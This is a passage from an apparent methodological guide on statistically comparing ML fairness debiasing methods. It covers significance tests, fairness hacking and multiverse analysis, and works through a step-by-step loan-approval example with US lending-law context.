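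Their alternative adapts to the group's size. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions both inside and outside the group, it uses a standard test based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation much like that of Barrainkua and colleagues. With either test, it reports a disparity only if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. For the small COMPAS group, it found no significant disparity in any of the 20 splits. On Adult, it detected a disparity in a large group that the threshold had missed because the gap was below 0.1.

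Test results may be consistently non-significant simply because there is too little data. Ferrara and colleagues find that if a model gives 90% of the population the unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is disadvantaged, even if every member gets that prediction. All 35 would get it by chance with a probability of 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. Researchers can calculate this minimum group size before comparing methods. If a group is smaller, the comparison cannot show that one method treats that group better, and researchers should say so instead of ranking the methods by the results.

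### Tests across many datasets

When a comparison covers many datasets, each dataset should contribute one result per method, averaged over its splits and seeds. Simson and colleagues' 136 FairGround scenarios come from 44 datasets, so treating them as 136 independent results would exaggerate the evidence. Even the 44 datasets are not fully independent, because some are versions of each other.

The usual procedure comes from Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. It starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' mean ranks differ more than chance would explain. With *k* methods, *N* datasets and mean ranks *R*₁ to *R*k, the statistic is

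χ² = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [*R*₁² + … + *R*k² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4].

If all methods are equally good, every mean rank should be near (*k* + 1)/2 and the statistic should be small. A large value shows that at least one method differs from the others, but not which one.

A critical difference diagram then shows which pairs differ. It places the methods along a line by mean rank and connects those whose mean ranks are not significantly different. In the common version, which uses the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks differ by more than *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)), where *q* is 2.95 for seven methods at the 5% level.

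In this test, the difference between two methods' mean ranks depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding three methods that fall between V and W on most datasets would push the mean ranks of V and W apart without any new evidence about either. Pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests avoid this problem. For V and W, the researcher takes the difference in their gaps on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets each method won. If the methods are equally good, the two totals should be similar.

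Seven methods make 21 pairs, so at the 5% level about one pair would look significant even if all seven were equal. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) covers more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs.

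With few datasets, even a perfect record proves little:

| Number of datasets | Difference in mean rank needed (seven methods, Nemenyi) | Smallest possible *p*-value (Wilcoxon, one pair) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.000002 |
| 44 | 1.4 | below 0.000001 |

Mean ranks of seven methods can differ by at most 6, so a study of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit would find a significant difference only if one method ranked near the top on all three datasets and another near the bottom. With the Wilcoxon test, a method that beats another on all five datasets in a study still isn't significantly better. After the Holm correction for 21 pairs of methods, even a method that wins on every dataset needs at least ten datasets for a significant result. A researcher who decides in advance to compare six methods only with the unmitigated baseline makes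 six tests instead of 21 and needs only eight datasets.

In their image benchmark, Tan and colleagues ran the Friedman and Nemenyi tests on 12 debiasing methods and the baseline, with seven datasets. Their published averages for the accuracy or AUC gap give mean ranks from 4.1 for GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the worst results, to 9.9 for resampling. With 13 entries and seven datasets, mean ranks must differ by 6.9 to be significant under the Nemenyi test, so even the best and worst methods can't be separated. The Friedman statistic is 18.1, below the 21.0 needed for significance. For this measure, the benchmark doesn't establish that any of the methods differ. Its claim that no method dominates is correct, but a test on only seven datasets was unlikely to find one that did.

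### What a mean rank can hide

The same benchmark includes Decoupled, a method that trains a separate classifier for each group. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, it had the second-smallest gap of the 13 entries. On Waterbirds, which groups photographs of birds by whether the background is land or water, its gap was 20.4 percentage points and its accuracy was 75%, compared with 2.9 points and 86% for the baseline. Its mean rank on the gap is still 7.9, better than those of five other methods.

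The mean rank doesn't show how badly a method failed on a dataset, because no result can rank below last. The next-largest gap on Waterbirds was 5.0 points, so Decoupled would still have ranked last there with a gap of 5.1. A hospital or bank that uses one model on one population can't offset a very large gap with better results on six other datasets.

A comparison should therefore report every method's difference from baseline on every dataset, and list each method's worst difference next to its mean rank. It also helps to count the datasets on which each method worsened the gap or the accuracy by more than a margin that matters in practice. Someone looking for a safe default might prefer a method with a middling mean rank and no serious failures.

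### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose seven methods are equally good, and each one's measured gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. If a researcher picks the method with the smallest measured gap, its error is on average 1.35 standard deviations below zero, so the method looks about 0.04 better than it is. If the researcher also keeps only the best of five seeds for each method, the winner is the best of 35 results and looks about 0.06 better. Testing all methods on the same people makes the methods' errors more alike and the exaggeration smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the 0.04 falls to about 0.03.

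Picking the method with the lowest number is enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats. As with tuning, the researcher can correct it with an untouched test set, by choosing the winner on the other data and then testing only the winner and the unmitigated baseline. The result can still be wrong by chance, but it no longer favours the winner. This correction works only once, because a researcher who gets a disappointing result and goes back to try another method has made the test set part of the selection.

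A single test set leaves the choice of split open. Someone who wants a particular answer could try 20 splits and report the best one. If their *p*-values were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 about 64% of the time with no real difference, though overlap between the splits makes the true figure lower. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, designed a test that leaves less room for this. It checks whether an organisation could replace its existing algorithm with one that is fairer and also more accurate for both groups:

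1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a candidate algorithm.
3. On the test part, test separately whether the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and fairer. Count it as an improvement only if all three tests are significant.
4. Repeat with new splits, and take the median of the *p*-values.
5. Conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 0.025, half of the usual 0.05.

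The stricter limit compensates for taking a median. If no improvement exists, each *p*-value falls below 0.025 at most 2.5% of the time, so on average at most 2.5% of the *p*-values fall below it. The median is below 0.025 only when at least half of the *p*-values are, which can happen at most 5% of the time, however strongly the splits depend on each other. Auerbach and colleagues also prove that someone who runs the whole procedure several times and reports the most favourable result is less likely to report a false finding than someone who does the same with single splits.

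They applied the test to the US health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. They showed that the hospital could make the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy, but could not establish that it could make the algorithm much more accurate without losing fairness.

### Fairness hacking

People can also choose the measure or the groups after seeing the results. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with *p*-hacking, in which scientists try analyses until one is significant. But scientists usually want a significant result, while a company accused of discrimination wants a nonsignificant one.

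One form keeps the fairness measure fixed and varies the protected attribute. Meding and Hagendorff trained a logistic regression on MEPS, the medical-spending survey, and calculated the gaps for all 134 yes/no attributes in the data. For race, they compared ordinary 95% intervals with intervals that allow for 134 tests (a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests):

| Measure | Gap, percentage points | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
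|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate difference | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity difference | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

The correction stops a critic from searching 134 attributes and presenting the one with the worst gap as proof of bias. But the first two gaps lose their significance only because of the other 133 attributes, so a company could also hide a real racial gap by adding attributes that nobody had asked about. To prevent both, the researcher has to list the attributes to be tested, with reasons, before looking at the data, and base the number of tests on that list.

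The other form is to keep the attribute fixed and vary the measure. On the same data, four of 12 measures pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people, so someone could choose measures to support either claim. Statistical corrections don't help here, because the measures can disagree even when chance plays no part. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk tool behind the dataset, gave medium or high scores more often to black defendants who did not reoffend than to white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of fairness hacking, but the case shows how easily someone could do it.

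They recommend choosing the measure in advance and justifying it by the harm that matters in the application. Researchers can register the choice publicly before the experiment, as medical researchers do with trials. Researchers who also calculate other measures should publish those results and explain why they did not base their conclusion on them.

### Multiverse analysis

Some choices in an experiment have no single right answer, such as whether to group ages into bands or how to treat very small ethnic groups. A multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology, runs the experiment under every reasonable combination of such choices and reports all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) brought it to fairness research in *One Model Many Scores*. They predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. They varied nine decisions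 about the model, including which features and groups to leave out of training, how to prepare age and income, the type of model, the cut-off, and how to balance the training and test sets. The options make 61,440 combinations, or "universes".

The equalized odds difference covered its full range, from 0 to 1, and many universes with similar predictive performance had very different fairness scores. The way of balancing the split accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. This is probably because the measure took the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, some of them tiny. The way of balancing the split mainly determines which people are in the test set, and a few members of a tiny group can determine the result.

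Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They compared white people with everyone else or compared all groups separately, kept or dropped certain groups, and used the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or US citizens only. These choices give 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model had a difference of 0.64 under the standard evaluation and zero under another. Tiny groups probably explain much of this range too, so the models were not necessarily fair to some populations and extremely unfair to others. But someone who wanted to present a model as fair could easily have found an evaluation that made it look fair.

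A researcher can also use a multiverse analysis to compare two debiasing methods. They run both methods under the same choices in each universe and record the difference. If V has the smaller gap in 95% of universes, its lead doesn't depend on arbitrary decisions. If V leads only when the evaluation drops small groups, the researcher should report that. The 95% is not a significance level, because all the universes use the same people and any peculiarity of the sample would affect them all. The researcher therefore still needs the corrected test alongside the multiverse analysis.

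The computation required is manageable, and varying only the evaluation requires no new training. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their universes, about 600, they identified nearly the same major decisions as in the full set, although the order of the minor ones was unreliable. The free Python package multiversum runs such analyses. It grew out of this study and is part of Simson's doctoral thesis, *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (2026).

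The list of universes should contain only choices the researcher would defend. Simson and colleagues included the removal of minority groups to show its effects, but they strongly discourage it in practice. They also warn against using the analysis to find the universe with the best fairness score. Luck would affect the best of 61,440 results far more than the best of seven.

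## Choosing a method for a particular system, step by step

A user can choose a debiasing method in seven steps. The early steps can save most of the work because they may show that there is no fairness gap worth fixing or that the setting rules out most methods. The example throughout is an invented bank that decides on 20,000 personal loan applications a year.

### Step 1: State the harm and set the limits

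The right fairness measure depends on the harm to be prevented. If a lender rejects too many applicants in one group who would repay, the measure is the equal opportunity difference. If one group gets too few loans regardless of its repayment record, the measure is the demographic parity difference. This measure is also safer when the recorded labels are biased, because it doesn't use them.

The bank suspects that it refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. It therefore measures the true positive rate of men minus that of women, and keeps the sign so that a reversal will show up as a negative number. Before looking at any results, it sets these limits:

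- It will act only if the gap is above 0.03, and a method must bring the gap down to 0.03 or less.
- Accuracy may fall by at most one percentage point, or 200 more wrong decisions a year.
- At most 100 of those extra errors may be loans that default, because a default costs far more than a refused customer.
- The bank must approve between 61% and 65% of applicants, because its funds are limited.
- Two methods count as equivalent if their gaps differ by less than 0.02 and their accuracy by less than half a point.

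### Step 2: Measure the unmitigated baseline

The bank has records of 25,000 past loans to people who stated their sex in a voluntary survey. Until recently it approved nearly everyone, so the records include many people whom a stricter model would refuse. The bank sets aside the latest 5,000 loans for a final check and randomly splits the other 20,000 ten times into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. In each test set, about 1,000 women and 2,000 men repaid, and about 1,000 people defaulted.

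The baseline is a gradient boosting model without debiasing. Its gap averages 0.08 over the ten splits, with three seeds each, and the standard deviation between splits is 0.02. The standard error, corrected for overlap between the splits, is 0.02 × √(1/10 + 1/3), or about 0.013, which gives a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.11. The whole interval is above 0.03, so the bank needs to reduce the gap.

If the average gap had been 0.00, the interval would have been −0.03 to 0.03. The bank would then have kept the baseline and gone straight to monitoring, because a debiasing method can widen a gap that is already small. If the average gap had been 0.04, the interval would have been 0.01 to 0.07, and the bank would have needed more data before deciding.

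### Step 3: Rule out what the setting forbids

The first restriction is usually access to the protected attribute. At LinkedIn, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, sort methods by where they need it:

| Where the user has the attribute | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Only methods that never use it, and no direct measurement of the gap |
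| Validation data | Measuring the gap and choosing between ordinary models by it |
| Training data as well | Reweighing, grid search, fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing |
| Every new decision as well | Group-specific thresholds and most other post-processing |

Hsu and colleagues advise users to measure the results they can get at each level before collecting more data. A small sample from volunteers may be enough to tune a model. They also warn about engineering effort. Post-processing tends to need the least, because a team can attach it to a finished model and test it against the original. Pre-processing tends to need the most, because it requires detailed knowledge of the features.

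The bank doesn't ask new applicants for their sex, so it can't use group-specific thresholds or reject option classification. Group-specific thresholds would otherwise be the natural first choice for a large tabular dataset.

The law can also rule out methods, and it changes. In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule amending Regulation B on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate.

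The CFPB's current *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender doesn't use that information to discriminate against an applicant on a prohibited basis such as sex or race. Separate cut-offs for men and women would give two applicants with the same score different decisions because of their sex. A US lender should therefore assume it cannot use separate cut-offs unless its lawyers conclude otherwise.

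A lender may be able to measure a gap with an attribute that it cannot use in decisions. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains that lenders subject to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender may not evaluate creditworthiness with information that the rules let it use only to test itself. Whether it may train a model on such an attribute is a question for its lawyers. The invented bank's lawyers have approved the survey data for training and testing.

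The 2026 amendment may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges it in federal court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the amended rule took effect on July 21 and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Lenders have to follow the rule unless the court sets it aside. If the court restores the effects test, a lender that never uses sex or race in its decisions could again face legal risk under Regulation B because of a gap between groups.

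### When a vendor controls the model

An organisation that buys a model often cannot inspect or retrain it, so it has few options besides post-processing. McConvey and colleagues simulated this situation for the Ontario college. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica on the college's data and treated the replica as closed. Advisers contact the students whom such a model flags as unlikely to complete their programmes.

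Two of the six methods widened the gap between international and domestic students:

| | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 91.6% | 75.6% | 16.0 |
| Reject option classification | 92.1% | 71.3% | 20.8 |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | 95.6% | 75.6% | 20.0 |

Both methods, as the team set them up, treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students are the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. When the team set reject option classification to favour the group with the lower rate, the gap fell to 8.6 points. The other method then changed no predictions. A user therefore has to name the disadvantaged group and check which way the gap moves. The result doesn't show that reject option classification generally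 fails, because the fault lay in the team's setup.

A narrower gap could still be bad for students. After the correction to reject option classification, the model wrongly predicted success for 49.9% of the domestic students who went on to fail or leave, up from 43.8%, so advisers would not have contacted them. Another method brought the groups' rates close together by flagging about half of all students, but advisers can handle only roughly 8–25%. A third method could bring the residency gap within 0.05 only by predicting that every student would fail.

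The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the study covers one college and the replica may make different errors from the real vendor's model, but any buyer could face the same restrictions. McConvey and colleagues recommend settling more in the contract, including information about the training data and features, regular audits, remedies if gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained. They acknowledge that many public institutions lack the expertise or bargaining power to get such terms. A buyer who can't get them can at least ask for scores rather than only decisions, because most post-processing methods need scores.

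### Step 4: Draw up a shortlist

The shortlist should contain the baseline, one simple method, and a few methods from different families that target the chosen measure. The bank picks:

- reweighing followed by gradient boosting, as the simple method;
- grid search with gradient boosting;
- a neural network with a training penalty for the gap in true positive rates;
- adversarial debiasing, in the version that doesn't take sex as an input.

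It also adds a neural network without debiasing, to separate the effect of debiasing from that of changing the model. Comparing model types is worthwhile because, when Hsu and colleagues tested nearly 400 variations on ten datasets, ordinary gradient boosting often beat debiased neural networks on both performance and fairness. They measured fairness by how well each group's scores matched its actual outcomes, so the result may not hold for the bank's fairness measure.

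Finding suitable methods takes effort. When proposing BiMi Sheets, Defrance and colleagues checked the documentation of 20 methods in five software packages. For 11 of the 13 AIF360 methods they checked, they found no clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute the method handles. They cite a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues in which practitioners found the documentation incomplete or too technical. A 2021 study by Lee and Singh found that practitioners want methods that fit into their existing software without invasive changes. A method that the team cannot maintain is a poor candidate, even if it ranks highly in a benchmark.

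Some would use a default method instead of comparing candidates, which saves a great deal of work. To compare them using 50 random settings per candidate on each of ten splits, the bank would have to train at least 3,000 models, and it would need staff who can recognise failed runs and test the differences between methods. Choosing a default in advance also prevents the bank from trying many methods and reporting only the one that makes it look good.

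The argument for a fresh comparison is that rankings change so much between datasets that a default method that works well on average may do little on the bank's data, or make the gap worse. A written plan can also prevent most selective reporting, provided the bank writes it before the comparison and publishes every result.

The choice between a full comparison and a default method should usually depend on the amount of data. If the bank had records of only 50 women who repaid, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.06, too large to distinguish methods that differ by 0.02. The bank would then do better to take a default, such as reweighing, and test only whether it is worse than the baseline. With 5,000 such women across its splits, the bank can learn something from a full comparison.

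### Step 5: Compare the methods on the user's own data

The bank tunes every candidate with the same number of random settings and selects models on the validation data. It then runs each selected model with three seeds on each of the ten splits, for 30 final runs per candidate. The averages on the test data are:

| Candidate | Failed runs | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Gap | Accuracy |
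|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (baseline) | 0 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 78.0% |
| Reweighing | 0 | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.050 | 77.9% |
| Grid search | 0 | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.020 | 77.4% |
| Neural network without debiasing | 0 | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 77.5% |
| Neural network with penalty | 1 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.015 | 77.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 9 | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.010 | 77.0% |

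Adversarial debiasing has the smallest gap, but in nine of its 30 runs the model approved nearly everyone. The table's averages exclude these failed runs. Including them would have made the gap look even smaller. The bank had decided to drop any method that failed in more than 10% of runs, which rules this one out. The bank retrains its model four times a year, and at a 30% failure rate the chance of at least one failure in a year is 76%.

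Reweighing reduces accuracy very little but leaves a gap of 0.05, which is above the bank's limit. If the bank had set the limit at 0.05, reweighing would have been the obvious choice.

That leaves grid search and the network with the penalty. The network's gap is smaller by 0.005 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.012 across the splits. The corrected 95% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.023, and the probability that the two gaps differ by less than 0.02 is about 95%. Their accuracy differs by only 0.3 points, and the two methods are equivalent by the bank's definition.

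Grid search's improvement over the baseline is much clearer. It reduces the gap by 0.06. If that reduction has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the splits, its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.09. If no method had met the limits, the bank would have kept the baseline and looked for another remedy, such as having a loan officer review rejected applicants who scored just below the cut-off.

### Step 6: Decide between equivalent methods on other grounds

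Ganesh and colleagues show how much similar methods can differ in other ways. They measured the training time of seven in-processing methods and their ambiguity, which is the share of people whose prediction depends on which of several similarly accurate models is used.

| Method | Training time, KDD Census | Ambiguity, Adult | Ambiguity, Portuguese bank data | Ambiguity, Folktables income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
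| No debiasing | 6 min 45 s | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| DiffDP | 6 min 50 s | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| HSIC | 10 min 5 s | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Prejudice Remover | 9 min 50 s | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6 min 50 s | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The running times of DiffDP and HSIC differ by only three and a quarter minutes per run, but this adds up to about 27 hours over 50 settings and ten splits. The difference disappears on small datasets such as COMPAS, where every method took about 30 seconds.

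Adversarial debiasing had high ambiguity on almost every dataset, which makes it a poor choice where people will ask for the reasons behind their decision. Prejudice Remover was as consistent as the undebiased model on the Portuguese bank data but far less consistent on Folktables income, so users have to measure its ambiguity on their own data. On COMPAS, ambiguity was already 0.93 without debiasing, so it was little help in choosing a method.

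Ambiguity is useful only for comparing models that are already good enough, because a model that refuses everyone is perfectly consistent. Each method also needs the same number of models, since adding a model can increase ambiguity but never reduce it. Ganesh and colleagues' figures come from default settings and might change with tuning.

Methods with similar scores also affect different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, propose a framework called FRAME, which compares a debiased model with the original by asking five questions:

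1. How many decisions changed?
2. How many changed for the better, and how many for the worse?
3. What share of people does the new model accept?
4. What kinds of people did the changes affect?
5. Does a gap remain within some subgroups, such as older people?

Researchers tuned several methods to similar accuracy and fairness on five tabular datasets. Of the people whose decisions changed under at least one method, less than 9% had their decisions changed under every method. A single unusual method can make this figure low, so a given pair of methods may overlap more in whose decisions they change.

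Repeating the same method can also affect different people. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times on Adult, with demographic parity as the target:

| Method | Predictions changed in an average run | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
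| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.06% |

The two post-processing methods are stable because they adjust the output of the same trained model each time. Exponentiated gradient changed the most predictions, but almost nobody's prediction changed in all ten runs. It was much more stable on COMPAS, where it changed 31.1% of predictions on average and the same 29.7% in every run.

The third FRAME question can expose an unfair comparison. *Reranking individuals* tested methods on Adult with default settings. Learning Fair Representations predicted high income for 0.5% of people and reject option classification for 39.3%, while the actual share was 23.9%. When Krco and colleagues tuned the same two methods to similar scores, the order reversed. Learning Fair Representations then predicted high income for about 17% and reject option classification for about 9%. The acceptance rate therefore depends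 heavily on the settings. A bank with a fixed budget could not use either 0.5% or 39.3%, so it should compare methods at acceptance rates it can afford.

*Reranking individuals* also measures how much debiasing changes the order of people's scores within each group, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same. On the Adult dataset, tau among women was 0.73 for the Disparate Impact Remover and 0.78 for adversarial debiasing. It was 0.002 for Learning Fair Representations, so a woman's rank among other women after debiasing was almost unrelated to her rank before.

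Such reordering makes sense only if the original order within a group is wrong. For example, a score that penalises career breaks might rank mothers too low among women. But suppose employers pay women 10% less than men at every level of education, and a model's scores for women are therefore 10% too low. The order among women is still right, and a cut-off of 0.45 for women and 0.50 for men removes the bias completely. *Reranking individuals* proves that group-specific thresholds are enough for a fair and optimal decision if the bias leaves the order within each group intact.

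The bank trains 20 models with each of its two remaining methods and compares their decisions on one test part of 4,000 people:

| | Grid search | Neural network with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one retraining, including tuning | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Ambiguity (baseline 0.10) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Decisions that differ from the baseline | 185 | 365 |
| Refusals changed to approvals | 90 | 175 |
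| Approvals changed to refusals | 95 | 190 |

Of the 470 people whose decisions change under either method, only 80 (17%) get a changed decision from both. The bank chooses grid search because it trains faster and its decisions depend less on the seed. It also reaches the same fairness limit with about half as many changed decisions. If the faster method had depended more on the seed, the bank would have given that more weight than speed, since it retrains only four times a year and can easily wait five hours.

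For every 4,000 applicants, grid search approves on average 35 more women who would repay, 50 fewer men who would repay and 10 more people who would default. That comes to 50 extra defaults a year, within the bank's limit of 100. Managers who find the effect on men unacceptable could limit how far any group's true positive rate may fall, but they would then have to rerun the comparison.

Finally, the bank tests grid search and the baseline on the 5,000 loans it set aside. The gap is 0.075 with the baseline and 0.028 with grid search, each with a standard error of about 0.015. The true gap with grid search may still be somewhat above 0.03, but the improvement holds up on new data, so the bank adopts grid search.

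### Step 7: Record the choice and monitor it

BiMi Sheets are a standard format for describing a debiasing method. Each sheet has six parts, which cover basic details such as version and licence, what the method does, where it fits into the training process, which definition of fairness it uses, what software it requires, and which datasets its developers tested it on. The sheet also records whether the method guarantees a level of fairness, only lets the user adjust its strength, or does neither. Defrance and colleagues published 24 sheets on a searchable website.

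A sheet describes a method but not why someone chose it, so the bank needs its own record of the choice, which lets anyone who disagrees see which judgement to dispute. The record should contain the limits from step 1, the excluded methods and why they were excluded, the results of every candidate including the failed runs, and the reasons for the final choice. For example, the reasons might read, "Grid search and the penalty network had equivalent gaps (0.020 and 0.015). We chose grid search for its lower ambiguity (0.12 against 0.21) and shorter retraining time."

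After every retraining, the bank should repeat the test for collapsed predictions and measure the gap on held-out records. It should also compare the approval rates of men and women who answer the survey, and the default rates of those it approves. These figures can reveal a change, but they don't measure equal opportunity, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

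To measure the gap after deployment, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, who number about 7,400 a year. If it approved one in ten of them, and all applicants stated their sex, the yearly estimate of the gap would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a return to 0.08. But nearly 400 of the 740 extra loans would default. The bank may reasonably decide that this costs too much, and instead run a smaller sample over several years or limit the sample to small loans.

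The bank should also decide now which changes will lead it to repeat the procedure. Good reasons include a new base model, a new source of data, a change in the law, and a clear shift in approval rates. It should include the unmitigated baseline each time, because the gap that justified debiasing may have disappeared.
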